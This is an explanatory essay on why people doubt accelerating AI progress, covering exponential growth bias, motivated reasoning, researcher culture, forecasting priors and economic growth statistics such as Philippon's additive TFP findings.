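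A disadvantage of logarithmic graphs is that many people misread them. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) showed 95 students in Vilnius invented case counts for three countries. When asked which of two countries a third would come to resemble, 96% of the students were right with the logarithmic scale and 60% with the ordinary one. When asked for the number of cases on a given day, only 42% were right with the logarithmic scale, compared with 86% with the ordinary one. The students underestimated later case numbers with the ordinary scale and overestimated them with the logarithmic one. A short lesson reduced mistakes with both scales, and it helped computer science students more than language students.

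A better grasp of growth doesn't always change what people want done about it. The participants who estimated in steps were more willing to support social distancing. The German students who got help approved more strongly of limits on contact, but their approval of closing restaurants or requiring masks wasn't clearly stronger. Changing the scale of a graph affected people's policy preferences in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, but made no difference to support for confinement in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*.

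### A straight line through AI progress

Some measures of AI grow fast enough for this bias to matter. One is the time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. Suppose it has just doubled from 1 hour to 2 hours in four months. Someone who extends the line adds an hour every four months and expects 11 hours after three years, about a day and a half of work. If the doubling continues, the time horizon will reach 1,024 hours, about half a year of full-time work. A person with an α of 0.5 would expect 86 hours, about two weeks of work.

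After the next four months, the straight-line forecast is 3 hours and the doubling gives 4, an error small enough to put down to chance. A sensible forecaster would then redraw the line using the latest four-month increase of 2 hours, and expect 20 hours at the end of the three years. Four months later, the same method raises the forecast to 36 hours, which is still far too low.

It is less certain whether this error explains people's actual beliefs about AI. In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 Americans when computers would manage various tasks. For each of four tasks that computers had already done, including beating professional poker players, the median answer was a date from 2020 to 2030. This shows that people didn't know what computers could already do, but they could have been unaware for many reasons, and the question didn't ask them to extend a trend.

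Meikle also predicted that laypeople would expect advanced AI later than experts did, but they expected it sooner. The median layperson gave machines an even chance of doing most human jobs by 2040, while the experts in an earlier survey had said 2045. For a computer that could pass for a person in an hour of typed conversation, the median was 2030 for laypeople and 2040 for experts. In later surveys, the public expected less AI progress than experts did, so which group expects faster progress depends on the question and the year.

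The format of a question may also affect how biased the answers are. The students in Schonger and Sele's study were much less biased when they estimated a time than when they estimated an amount, and many surveys about AI ask for a time, such as when machines will reach a given level. Exponential growth bias is therefore more likely to distort answers about how capable AI will be in 2030 than answers about when it will match people.

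### What the bias leaves unexplained

Exponential growth bias is a mistake about what a constant growth rate leads to, so it can't by itself explain why someone doubts that the rate will rise. The economists who forecast growth of 3.5% a year even with very capable AI gave their answer as a yearly rate. They had nothing to compound, so something else probably made them cautious.

The bias can even make people see acceleration where there is none. Someone who expects progress to come in equal steps will take the growing steps of steady exponential growth as a sign that progress has sped up. The same person can underestimate future progress and later feel that it has sped up.

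People also underestimate how much a change in the growth rate matters. Schonger and Sele asked how many cases a country would avoid in 30 days if protective measures cut growth from 26% a day to 9%. The answer is about 985,000, but the median guess was 8,600, or 82,000 among students who worked with doubling times. These guesses were further off than the students' separate forecasts for the two rates would suggest. If people misjudge a rise in growth the same way, even those who expect progress to accelerate may underestimate the consequences. That error wouldn't give them a reason to doubt the acceleration itself.

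People also have a good reason to guess below an exponential curve. Schonger and Sele note that such curves describe many processes "at least for some periods of time". The United States had about 25,000 confirmed cases of COVID-19 on 22 March 2020 and 50,000 three days later. At that pace, the number of cases would have passed the country's population in about six weeks, so growth had to slow.

This makes some of the experiments harder to interpret. Meikle's bank promised a fixed return, so a low guess was wrong. But when Jäckle and Ettensperger asked German students in November 2020 to estimate American cases for the previous April, some may have remembered that the spread had slowed, so a low answer could reflect knowledge as well as bias. The other group had instructions to double the number every three days, which gave them a growth rate to assume as well as a method of calculation.

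One way to tell an error from a judgment is to ask people what would happen if the trend continued. In the AI example, someone who answers 11 hours has miscalculated, but someone who answers 1,024 hours and still expects less is judging that the trend will slow. That judgment could be right, for instance because money or computing power runs short.

That claim still has to be strong to justify the straight line. If the doubling time lengthened at once from four months to eight and stayed there, the time horizon would still reach about 45 hours in three years, four times the straight-line forecast of 11 hours. For it to reach only 11 hours, each doubling would have to take twice as long as the one before (8 months, then 16, then 32).

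## How dislike, reputation and failed predictions feed disbelief

A person can calculate growth correctly and still not believe the result. They may dislike what it implies, worry about what colleagues would think if they accepted it, or remember equally bold forecasts that failed. These pressures can affect even people who work with growth rates every day and are unlikely to get the compounding wrong.

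### Dislike of the conclusion

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) defines motivated reasoning as the tendency to reach the conclusions one wants to reach. Meikle, whose dissertation also tested guesses about compound growth, thinks this affects beliefs about AI because people don't want machines to surpass them and so conclude that it won't happen. In the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* (2024), he compares this to a healthy person who has a 40% lifetime risk of cancer but estimates it at 20%. He expects the effect mostly where the facts are ambiguous, as they are for AI several decades ahead.

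To test this, Meikle asked 802 Americans to compare the intelligence of computers with that of either humans or chimpanzees. They chose which was more intelligent, and whether by a hundred, a thousand or a million times, then chose a rate at which computers improve, from 1% to 250% a year. Meikle used their answers to calculate how the two would compare after 50 years and asked how much they agreed with the result, on a scale from 1 to 7. For example, someone who put humans a thousand times ahead and chose 50% a year was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans.

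Average agreement was 4.29 among people who had read about humans and 4.54 among those who had read about chimpanzees. The difference is small. If we drew one person at random from each group, the one who had read about chimpanzees would give the higher rating about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

Some people in the full sample had nothing unwelcome to reject, because at 1% growth a year humans who start ahead stay ahead. At 50% or more, computers overtake humans from any of the starting gaps. Among the 318 people who chose those rates, agreement was 4.31 for humans and 4.89 for chimpanzees, a clearer difference than in the full sample. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so even the people who read that computers would overtake humans leaned slightly towards agreement. Meikle and Bonner (2024), in *Unaware and Unaccepting*, conclude that people reject such implications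 even when they have predicted the growth rate themselves, but the ratings in the dissertation support only the weaker claim that people accept them a little less readily.

Something other than dislike may explain the difference. Many people may think computers already outdo chimpanzees, so a forecast of a huge lead would surprise them less. "Times more intelligent" also has no clear meaning. Meikle defined intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals but gave no unit, and he acknowledges that participants may not have placed computers and living creatures on the same scale.

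In another experiment, 639 Americans rated their agreement with four forecasts, including one that machines will be capable of most of today's human tasks by 2060. Some participants read only the forecasts, while others read them with a bad consequence, such as mass unemployment or computers governing humans, or a good one, such as the freedom to pursue one's passions. Average agreement was 4.16 with no consequence, 4.15 with good consequences and 3.66 with bad ones. A randomly chosen participant who read only the forecasts would agree more than one who read them with bad consequences about 61% of the time.

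This is stronger evidence that dislike matters, but the comparison has a flaw. "Machines will do most tasks, creating mass unemployment" contains two claims, and both together can't be more likely than the first alone. A person who expects capable machines and plenty of new jobs should agree less with the full statement than with its first claim, however they feel about unemployment. Adding a good consequence also added a second claim, but agreement didn't fall. People may have wanted to believe the good consequences, or found them more plausible than the bad ones. For example, it is easier to believe that passengers will sleep in self-driving cars than that governments will forbid people to drive.

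A third experiment, with 909 participants, raises doubts about whether such ratings measure forecasts at all. Meikle told participants that machines would affect 50,000 of 125 million American jobs in 2018, and that this number would grow by 50,000, by 10% or by 50% a year. They rated a statement that machines would affect essentially all jobs by the year 4516, 2101 or 2055, depending on the growth rate. In a pleasant version, machines helped people do their jobs and brought prosperity, and in an unpleasant one, they replaced people and brought poverty.

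Participants' agreement was 4.09 for the pleasant version of the scenario and 3.48 for the unpleasant one. Setting the scenario in 2055 instead of 4516, nearly 2,500 years earlier, lowered agreement by less, from 3.99 to 3.63. Many participants were therefore probably reacting to the scenario as a whole. Meikle also expected dislike to make people even more reluctant to accept the results of fast growth, but found no clear sign of this.

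In Meikle's comparison, the 388 laypeople expected advanced AI sooner than the experts did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if dislike delayed people's forecasts. The gap was widest for high-confidence forecasts. The median layperson saw a 90% chance of machines that can do most human jobs by 2055, and the median expert by 2075. The comparison is imperfect because the experts answered between 2009 and 2013 and the laypeople in 2017. Meikle suggests that experts may be more aware of the technical difficulties.

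All of Meikle's participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and earned between 10 and 30 cents. They don't represent the American public, let alone the specialists whose doubts matter most. Dislike also doesn't explain some of those doubts well. The economists who expected growth of only 3.5% from very capable AI were doubting an outcome that most economists would welcome. Leaders in AI safety expect advanced AI soon, even though they have thought hard about how it could go wrong.

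### What colleagues will think

A researcher may not object to the conclusion but still hesitate to defend it in front of colleagues. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that do AI research. The interviews showed a divide between researchers at universities and those at the leading AI companies.

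The company researchers all said they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work, and some said their leaders encouraged it. Academics had often given the subject little thought. One doctoral student said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticize seem to know too little. Field and colleagues attribute this culture to decades of unfulfilled promises about AI and to peer review, which rewards criticism.

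Fear of ridicule can make a profession look more sceptical than it is. Suppose 40 of 100 researchers think an intelligence explosion likely, but half of them keep quiet while all 60 doubters speak freely. An outsider hears 20 believers and 60 doubters, and concludes that only a quarter of the profession thinks it likely. Young researchers who base their views on what they hear may then become more doubtful.

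But academics also express doubt in private. Field and colleagues promised their interviewees anonymity, and academics were still more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents didn't have to defend their answers in public, and more of them still doubted the explosion argument than believed it. Concern for reputation may have shaped some of those opinions over the years, but the results can't be explained simply by a majority of believers hiding their views.

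Company researchers have the opposite incentives. Some sceptical interviewees pointed out that AI companies answer to investors and gain by exaggerating what their systems can do. A startup founder said the companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, which depends on managing investors' expectations. Self-selection widens the divide, since interviewees at the companies said "deep believers" often leave universities to join them. If people join a company because they expect an explosion, agreement among its staff is weak evidence that they are right.

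Company researchers may also know more. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen how fast the systems improved and had watched one argument after another for an imminent slowdown turn out to be false. That experience is stronger evidence about the recent pace of AI progress than about a feedback loop that has yet to run without people.

The views of the two cultures overlap. Sixteen of the 25 interviewees raised technical objections to explosive growth, and since only nine interviewees were academics, at least seven of the objectors worked outside academia. Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

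The sample is also small and unusual. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to take part. They found seven of the 25 participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and eight through workshops at two AI conferences. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme. People who had never taken the subject seriously were therefore unlikely to appear, although the interviewers asked participants to suggest others who disagreed with them. Five of the nine academics were doctoral students, so some of the contrast may be between students and experienced scientists. Only one author identified the themes in the transcripts, and the team used the AI system Claude to classify people's positions for its charts.

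### When "that's absurd" is a sound starting point

Academics are cautious about AI partly because they remember earlier forecasts that failed. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky (2021) tries to work out how much those failures should count. He gives about a 50% chance that AI able to do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology will arrive by 2060. His first reaction to such forecasts was that they were too wild.

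Karnofsky thinks this reaction usually rests on a simple comparison. When a founder says her startup will be the next Google, we compare it with the many startups that never became anything like Google. This gives us a prior, a starting probability before we look at the details. The founder then has to show what makes her company different.

For AI, one obvious comparison is with the years in which people have tried and failed to build it. A classic rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace says that if something has failed to happen in N years, the chance that it also fails to happen in the next m years is

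(N + 1) / (N + m + 1)

The rule assumes that every yearly chance of success between 0 and 1 was equally plausible at the start. A short record of failure is then only weak evidence that something is impossible. Counting from 1956, researchers had tried for 65 years by 2021. The chance of another 15 years without success was 66/81, which leaves about a 19% chance of success by 2036. After a thousand years of failure, the chance of success in the next 15 years would be only 1.5%.

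Karnofsky cites a more elaborate version of this calculation from Open Philanthropy, a foundation he was then helping to run. Its best guess was 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Those figures are well below his own, but ordinary evidence about AI could make up the difference.

Other comparisons make the claim look far less likely. Karnofsky also argues that this may be the most important century in history. If humanity's past and future together contain 100,000 centuries, a century chosen at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. But if there is a 10% chance that humanity will found a lasting, galaxy-wide civilization in the next 100 centuries, and the founding century would be the most important, then each of those centuries has a chance of about 1 in 1,000. The second comparison makes the prior 100 times higher without using any evidence about AI.

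Someone who starts by giving a claim a probability of only 1 in 1,000 can still be persuaded, whereas no evidence can move someone who starts at zero. Evidence that is 100 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false raises the probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 9%, and a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises it to about 91%.

The history of AI may also contain fewer failed predictions than people remember. Muehlhauser reviewed past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy. According to Karnofsky's summary of the review, optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and few experts discussed such AI as a medium-term prospect afterwards. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. Muehlhauser wasn't sure he would have recognized the early optimism as mistaken at the time, so that period is still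 a reason for caution.

Predicted dates that proved wrong count most against new dates that forecasters reach by similar methods. They count much less against the claim that progress would accelerate if AI systems did the research, because AI systems didn't do the research in the decades those predictions covered.

Some people reject the claim because it sounds absurd, without comparing it to anything in particular. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, the blogger Scott Alexander quotes Yudkowsky on when this reaction misleads us. It does so when we know a law that should override appearances, such as the physics that makes a helium balloon rise although most objects fall, or when we ignore abstract evidence because its conclusion looks silly. It also does so when we judge a distant future by surface features of the present that won't last. In 1913, for instance, prosecutors accused the radio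 pioneer Lee de Forest of misleading investors with the "absurd" claim that people would soon send the human voice across the Atlantic.

Yudkowsky goes further and claims that, over the last few centuries, people would have done better to say "I don't know" than to call forecasts absurd. This is doubtful, because we remember absurd-sounding forecasts that came true more readily than those that didn't. Suppose one person gives every such forecast a 1% chance and another gives each a 50% chance. Under the logarithmic score, a standard measure that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, the first person does worse only if more than about 15% of the forecasts come true.

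Alexander gives the example of someone who hears about evolution, finds it absurd that monkeys could turn into humans, and decides that the question needs no more thought. Surprise is a reasonable first reaction, but stopping there is a mistake because no fossil or experiment can then change the person's mind.

A sceptic can avoid this mistake by saying in advance what evidence would count. Field and colleagues asked their interviewees about milestones and about what would change their minds, and 22 of the 25 transcripts contain an answer. One researcher at a large technology company would have more reason to think an intelligence explosion was closer if AI models got better at judging research ideas, including ideas in fields whose papers they hadn't trained on. Someone who can name such a result still thinks an intelligence explosion is possible, however unlikely.

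### Motives for believing

People who expect an intelligence explosion also have motives for their belief. Some hold shares in AI companies or depend on investors, and others have built careers on the importance of the subject. Karnofsky acknowledges that people throughout history have claimed their own work was enormously important, and that most of them must have been wrong. He answers that readers should judge whether the arguments are better and the people more trustworthy this time, and he thinks anyone who has read that far into his series is well placed to do so. This is a weak safeguard, because most readers who get that far found the idea appealing.

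Repetition can also help dramatic claims spread. In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, Davies and Roy-Stang (2025) apply research on bias to AI. They point out that people tend to believe what they hear often, whether a prediction of doom or a company's assurance that its products are safe. But people may underrate a catastrophe without precedent because they have no example to recall. Davies and Roy-Stang ran no experiments of their own, so they can't say which effect is stronger.

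*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by a researcher who used to study how such biases work in the brain, applies the same criticism to AI safety. The essay argues that bias has more influence where direct evidence is scarce, as it is for AI's future effects. It adds that small effects in experiments can understate the problem, because bias enters complex thinking at several stages and compounds.

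Suppose an argument has five steps, and an unbiased person would give each an 80% chance if the earlier steps hold. The whole argument then has a 33% chance of being right. A believer who rates every step at 90% gets 59%, and a doubter who rates every step at 70% gets 17%. Each is off by only 10 percentage points per step, but the believer thinks the conclusion is more than three times as likely as the doubter does. Meikle's small effects could therefore matter more in a long argument about the future than in a single rating.

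People who rely on such judgments can give extra weight to opinions that run against the speaker's incentives. The professor who told Field and colleagues about academia's culture of scepticism also said he saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student. A researcher at a leading AI company objected to the "all or nothing" view of self-improvement and expected the change to be much more gradual. Both could be mistaken, but neither said what people in their position have most reason to say.

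## Everyday experience and the growth statistics of the past century

Some people doubt that progress is accelerating because they see no speed-up when they compare their lives with their grandparents' or look at how fast the economy has grown. This kind of doubt is the hardest to dismiss because it doesn't depend on a mistake about compound growth or a motive for disbelief.

### A grandmother born in the 1880s

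In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) compares his life with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, antibiotics, most vaccines, nuclear power and the computer. In 1924 she became one of the first people in her neighbourhood to own a car. Over her lifetime, child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80%.

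Nordmann, born in 1956, considers information technology and the birth-control pill the main technological advances of his lifetime. He watched men walk on the moon, "with little to come of it", and wrote in 2008 that biotechnology and nanotechnology had not yet affected his life at all.

The economist Robert Gordon makes a similar comparison of American homes in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). In 1870 a typical home had no electricity, running water or telephone, and residents carried in water and fuel. By 1940 many city homes had all three, along with gas and a sewer connection. A person today could manage in such a home, though they would miss television, air conditioning and the internet.

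The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, extends the argument to the whole economy in *Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating*. It concludes that change today is "likely slower" than in some earlier periods. Registered motor vehicles in the United States rose from 8,000 in 1900 to 22 million in 1926, doubling about every 2.3 years, nearly the pace of Moore's law. Radio spread from 10% of households in 1925 to 68% ten years later. Home robots had been on sale since 2002 and consumer 3D printers since 2010, but neither was in anywhere near half of homes when ITIF wrote.

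These examples are less convincing than they look. New products start from almost nothing, so the successful ones always grow quickly at first. ITIF chose cars and radio knowing that they had succeeded, and chose several of its recent examples because they hadn't. Comparing smartphones with the failed inventions of 1910 would give the opposite impression. ITIF's counts of cars and kilowatt-hours also measure adoption, which ITIF itself calls a poor guide because most Americans were too poor to buy an early telephone. It recommends comparing how fast people develop technology instead. ITIF also has a reason to prefer its conclusion, because it worries that people who believe in unprecedented change will want to slow technology down.

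ITIF's point that people have long thought their own era unprecedented is better supported. In 1970 the futurist Alvin Toffler wrote that the change around him was probably "bigger, deeper, and more important than the industrial revolution". In 2014 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee described a "second machine age" in similar terms. Both claims could be true, since yearly gains keep getting larger even at a constant growth rate.

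### Moving a person through time

A popular thought experiment suggests that progress has sped up enormously. Cars, aircraft and video calls would astonish someone brought forward 300 years from the early 1700s. To be as astonished by the early 1700s, a person might have to come from 3,000 years earlier. Even that traveller would find people still ploughing with animals, crossing the sea under sail and burning wood to keep warm.

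This is a good argument that the last three centuries brought far more change than the three before them. But it compares long averages, so it can't show when the pace increased. Growth might have jumped in the nineteenth century and stayed level since.

Shorter trips are a better test of recent decades. Suppose one person travels from 1906 to 1966 and another from 1966 to 2026. The first leaves a world where few homes have electricity and finds jet aircraft, television and antibiotics. The second already knows about these but has never seen a smartphone or a computer that holds a conversation. Nordmann's comparison implies that the earlier trip is more shocking. Someone who uses AI systems every day might choose the later one, and there is no agreed way to measure shock.

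The result also depends on whether people are shocked by proportional or absolute differences. If proportional differences shock them, a constant growth rate would make every 300-year trip equally shocking, so the thought experiment implies that the rate rose at some point. But the most recent trip would always be the most shocking if they react to absolute differences, even if the growth rate had never changed.

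### What people forget and what they list

People get used to new technology and stop noticing it. In a comment below Nordmann's essay, one reader wrote that he had started with the same impression but changed his mind while listing developments since about 1957. His list has more than a hundred items, including container shipping, cash machines, MRI scans, satellite navigation and nearly painless dentistry. Most matter less than electric light, but together they may matter a great deal. Another reader complained that the essay's timeline showed a very large light bulb and a very small personal computer.

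Steady progress can also become less visible. An 80% fall in child mortality over about 80 years is a fall of about 2% a year. If 25 of every 100 children died young at the start, 5 did at the end. Another 80 years at that rate would reduce the number to 1, saving 4 more children per 100, compared with 20 in the first period. Few families would notice this second improvement, though it would be proportionally as large as the first.

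The comparison also favours the grandmother's era because we already know which inventions of the 1880s changed the world, and it is too early to tell which inventions of the 2020s will. Electric power, for example, had its largest effect on productivity decades after it was invented.

Lists of historic milestones have the opposite bias because they include too many recent events. Like Becker, the physicist Theodore Modis has criticized Kurzweil's charts on these grounds. If equally important milestones happened once a year, and a compiler's chance of including each one were 10 divided by its age in years, the list would contain about seven milestones from 10 to 20 years ago and about seven from 1,000 to 2,000 years ago. The average gap between listed milestones would shrink from over 140 years to less than a year and a half, even though the actual pace never changed.

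On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, these shrinking gaps lie along a straight line, the same pattern Kurzweil took as evidence of acceleration. Forgetting is unlikely to explain his whole pattern, since some of the early gaps, such as the one between stone tools and farming, were very long. But the chart can't show how much of the trend is real, particularly in the last century or two. To judge that period, we need measurements that don't depend on anyone's choice of events.

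### Two percent a year

Inflation-adjusted income per person in the United States has grown by close to 2% a year for about 150 years, enough to make the average American almost twenty times as rich. Growth collapsed during the Great Depression and was unusually fast during the Second World War, but income then returned to about the same path. Electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet all spread during this period without a lasting rise in the growth rate.

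The economy grew no faster in 2000 than in 1900, even though researchers in 2000 had computers, electron microscopes and a century of additional knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that technology in general speeds up its own progress.

Even a spectacular technology may add to output slowly. As ITIF points out, a computer that is twice as fast isn't twice as valuable, because it mostly does the same things faster. If every doubling in speed is worth the same to users, twenty doublings make computers about a million times faster but add only twenty times the value of the first doubling.

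### More research for the same growth

The growth rate stayed level while far more people worked on raising it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two quantities:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

If the number of researchers rises and growth doesn't, research productivity must have fallen. According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, the number of Americans in research and development has risen more than twentyfold since 1930, while their productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. The country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep the same growth rate. NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* (2017) describes the same fall in research productivity in medicine and crop yields.

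Since the 1930s, research effort in the United States has risen twentyfold, while research productivity has fallen to one forty-first of its earlier level. Together, these changes imply a growth rate about half that of the 1930s.

The eighteen-fold rise in research effort behind Moore's law also comes from Bloom and colleagues' paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* According to reading-group slides on the paper, they added up the research spending of the main chipmakers and equipment suppliers, then divided it by the wage of highly educated workers. The figure is therefore not a headcount, because it treats money spent on laboratories and machines as if it paid for researchers. Chip density grew by about 35% a year throughout, while research productivity halved about every ten years.

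The blog Nintil questions which companies belong in the spending total. It doubts, for example, that Broadcom or Analog Devices ever made a chip that appears on a Moore's law chart. But Nintil's graph shows that Intel accounts for far more of the spending than any other company, so removing a few doubtful firms might not change the trend much. Nintil also suggests that some companies may have become worse at research.

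Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* raises a more basic objection to the comparison. Since the early 1970s, about 25 doublings had made chips some 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would add another 32 million times the original density, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more researchers than the first. By Becker's figures, transistors increased two-million-fold while research increased eighteen-fold, so the number of transistors added per unit of research has risen about 100,000-fold.

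Chip research has become vastly more productive if each transistor is worth the same to users, but much less productive, as Bloom and colleagues conclude, if each doubling is worth the same. The economy still grows by about 2% a year even though chips have two million times as many transistors, which suggests that the second assumption is closer to the truth.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) challenges the conclusion that ideas are the bottleneck. It tracked the patents of American firms over 45 years. Firms now get more patents for the same research input, and those whose patents grow faster still tend to raise their productivity faster. But the average growth of firms, after accounting for their patents, has declined.

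Patent counts don't measure the size of each invention, so firms could be patenting smaller ideas without the counts showing it. The steady link between patents and productivity makes a large fall in the value of patents less likely, though it doesn't rule one out. If Fort and colleagues are right, research works about as well as it used to, and something else is holding growth back. Their explanation would change what governments should do about slow growth, but it gives no reason to think growth has accelerated.

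### Growth in equal steps

In *Additive Growth*, the economist Thomas Philippon (2022) argues that technology in the broad economic sense never grew at a steady rate in the first place. He studies total factor productivity (TFP), the A in the standard equation

Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and α is a number of about 0.3 that reflects the importance of capital. Textbooks assume that A grows by a constant percentage. In American data since the Second World War, Philippon finds that it grows by a constant amount. With TFP set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year.

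The table shows what equal steps imply. The figures for output per hour are based on the assumption that firms add capital as TFP rises, which makes output per hour proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)).

| Year | TFP | TFP growth | Output per hour | Yearly gain in output per hour | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1 | 2.5% | 1 | 0.035 | 3.5% |
| 1987 | 2.0 | 1.2% | 2.7 | 0.047 | 1.8% |
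| 2019 | 2.8 | 0.9% | 4.3 | 0.054 | 1.3% |

The yearly gain in living standards still grows, because better technology makes additional capital worthwhile. Around 2010, output rose by about $1,560 per full-time worker each year. But the growth rate keeps falling, and it would approach zero if total factor productivity continued to rise in equal steps. Economists who expect a steady rate have spent decades trying to explain why productivity growth slowed, but on Philippon's account they were wrong to expect one.

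To test this, Philippon imagines two forecasters in 1983 who have seen the data since 1947. One fits a constant growth rate and the other a straight line. Both models fit the past equally well, but the straight line predicts the years up to 2019 much better. He also made ten-year forecasts for 23 countries with records going back to 1890, and the straight-line forecasts had smaller errors in every country.

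For this series, people who extended a straight line would have forecast better than economists who assumed a constant growth rate. Exponential growth bias has little effect at such low growth rates. The result doesn't justify straight-line forecasts for computing, where growth of 35% a year continued for decades.

*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) formally tests whether US total factor productivity (TFP) grows at a constant rate or by equal amounts. The test starts with a 90% probability on the constant rate and updates both models' trends as new data come in. For each year, it compares the probabilities that the two models' forecasts from ten years earlier gave to the actual level of TFP. The evidence was inconclusive until the late 1960s, but by the end of the data in 2022, almost all the probability had shifted to growth by equal amounts.

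Jones and colleagues also tested the forecasts of professional economists, who have a stronger incentive to be right than to use a convenient theory. These forecasts also fitted growth in equal steps. So did TFP in most of the other countries, most clearly in Taiwan, but the evidence for China was ambiguous.

According to a critique of the original paper, reported in a comment on the forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear*, exponential curves look better over longer periods, and recent data favour a straight line mainly because of how the models treat random errors. Philippon agrees that a single line can't describe several centuries. The point about errors is also reasonable, because a model with a constant growth rate usually assumes that random fluctuations grow with the level of TFP. In the United States they stayed about the same size while TFP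 rose eightfold, so the model could do badly even if it had the right trend. But the linear model still did better when Jones and colleagues allowed the size of the fluctuations to change, and in a separate test that compared only the central forecasts.

How straight the line looks also depends on a convention. Economists can attach technology to labour alone and write

Y = K^α × (B × L)^(1 − α)

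With the same data, B equals A^(1/(1 − α)), so B rises by increasing amounts when A rises by equal amounts. TFP falls below a straight line when the contribution of better schooling is removed. These choices affect whether people should call growth linear, but they don't reveal any acceleration. The growth rate of B is always the growth rate of A divided by 1 − α, so the two growth rates fall together.

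Equal steps don't explain why research has become less productive either, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. Research effort has risen more than twentyfold since 1930 while the yearly step in TFP has stayed about the same, so the gain per unit of research has fallen to less than a twentieth of what it was. The objection in Equitable Growth reverses the result for computer chips, but not for the economy as a whole.

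### Output that the statistics miss

Economists calculate TFP growth as the remainder of output growth after accounting for capital and labor, as The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* points out. If the statistics understate output growth, they therefore understate technological progress too. Output statistics can miss the value of free services, for example. A phone can replace a camera, a map and an encyclopedia, and measured spending may fall even though its owner is better off.

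A measurement error can hide acceleration only if it grows over time. If the statistics had missed one percentage point of growth every year since 1900, true growth would have been about 3% instead of 2%, but just as steady. If true growth had risen from 2% to 4% while the statistics kept showing 2%, the economy would be 21% larger than the official figure after ten years and 79% larger after thirty. Free maps and messages are useful, but they seem unlikely to be worth that much.

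Older statistics missed important gains too. When a vaccine saved a child's life, GDP included little more than the cost of the injection. Nordmann's grandmother lived through the largest improvements of this kind, so counting them properly might make the early twentieth century look even better compared with recent decades.

It is too early to tell from the productivity data what AI will do. The series that Jones and colleagues used ends in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and a few years of fast growth since then would be little evidence of a lasting change. In Philippon's American data, the typical random fluctuation in a year is about as large as the usual yearly increase, so TFP can fail to grow one year and grow at twice its usual pace the next. Productivity also grew faster around 2000, as computers and the internet spread. This weakened the evidence that productivity rises by equal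 amounts each year, but the evidence recovered when the boom ended.

Jones and colleagues calculate how long it takes to distinguish growth by a constant percentage each year from growth by a constant amount. After t years at an initial growth rate g, the two paths differ by roughly (gt)²/2 times the starting level. With growth of 2% and random errors of 1%, the gap takes about ten years to reach two standard deviations. A large jump in growth would be detectable sooner, but a modest one could go unnoticed for most of a decade.

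### What steady growth rules out

The growth record contradicts the claim that technology as a whole accelerated over the past century, at least in the United States and as far as economic output can measure it. It also counts against the idea that better research tools are enough to make growth accelerate. Computers transformed research in almost every field, but the economy's growth rate rose only briefly.

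But even Philippon's account includes acceleration over longer periods. Using British incomes for the years before 1890, he finds that the yearly steps became larger in the late 1600s, around 1830 and around 1930. TFP grew by about 0.35%, 0.8% and 3.3% a year at the start of these three eras. The growth rate gradually fell within each era, but each jump raised it to a higher level than the previous jump had. Philippon connects the later jumps with industrial revolutions, including the spread of electricity and the combustion engine, and puts the chance of another at 0.5% to 1% a year.

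Three jumps are too few to support a precise forecast, and people may not recognize the next one quickly. On Philippon's estimates, a forecaster in Britain would not have understood the change of 1830 until about 1850. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) expects a similar delay, arguing that AI could advance rapidly and cause major changes while its effect on total growth looks modest for years, or even a couple of decades. Flat growth in the late 2020s would therefore be weak evidence that AI has changed nothing.

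The statistics also do not show what happens when a technology improves the process that produces it. Philippon gives the example of a microscope that helps researchers find new molecules that improve people's health. Exponential growth requires each discovery to contribute to the next, so the molecules would have to help someone build a better microscope. He finds it hard to think of examples of such feedback outside computing, and considers it almost impossible in services "short of a true AI revolution".

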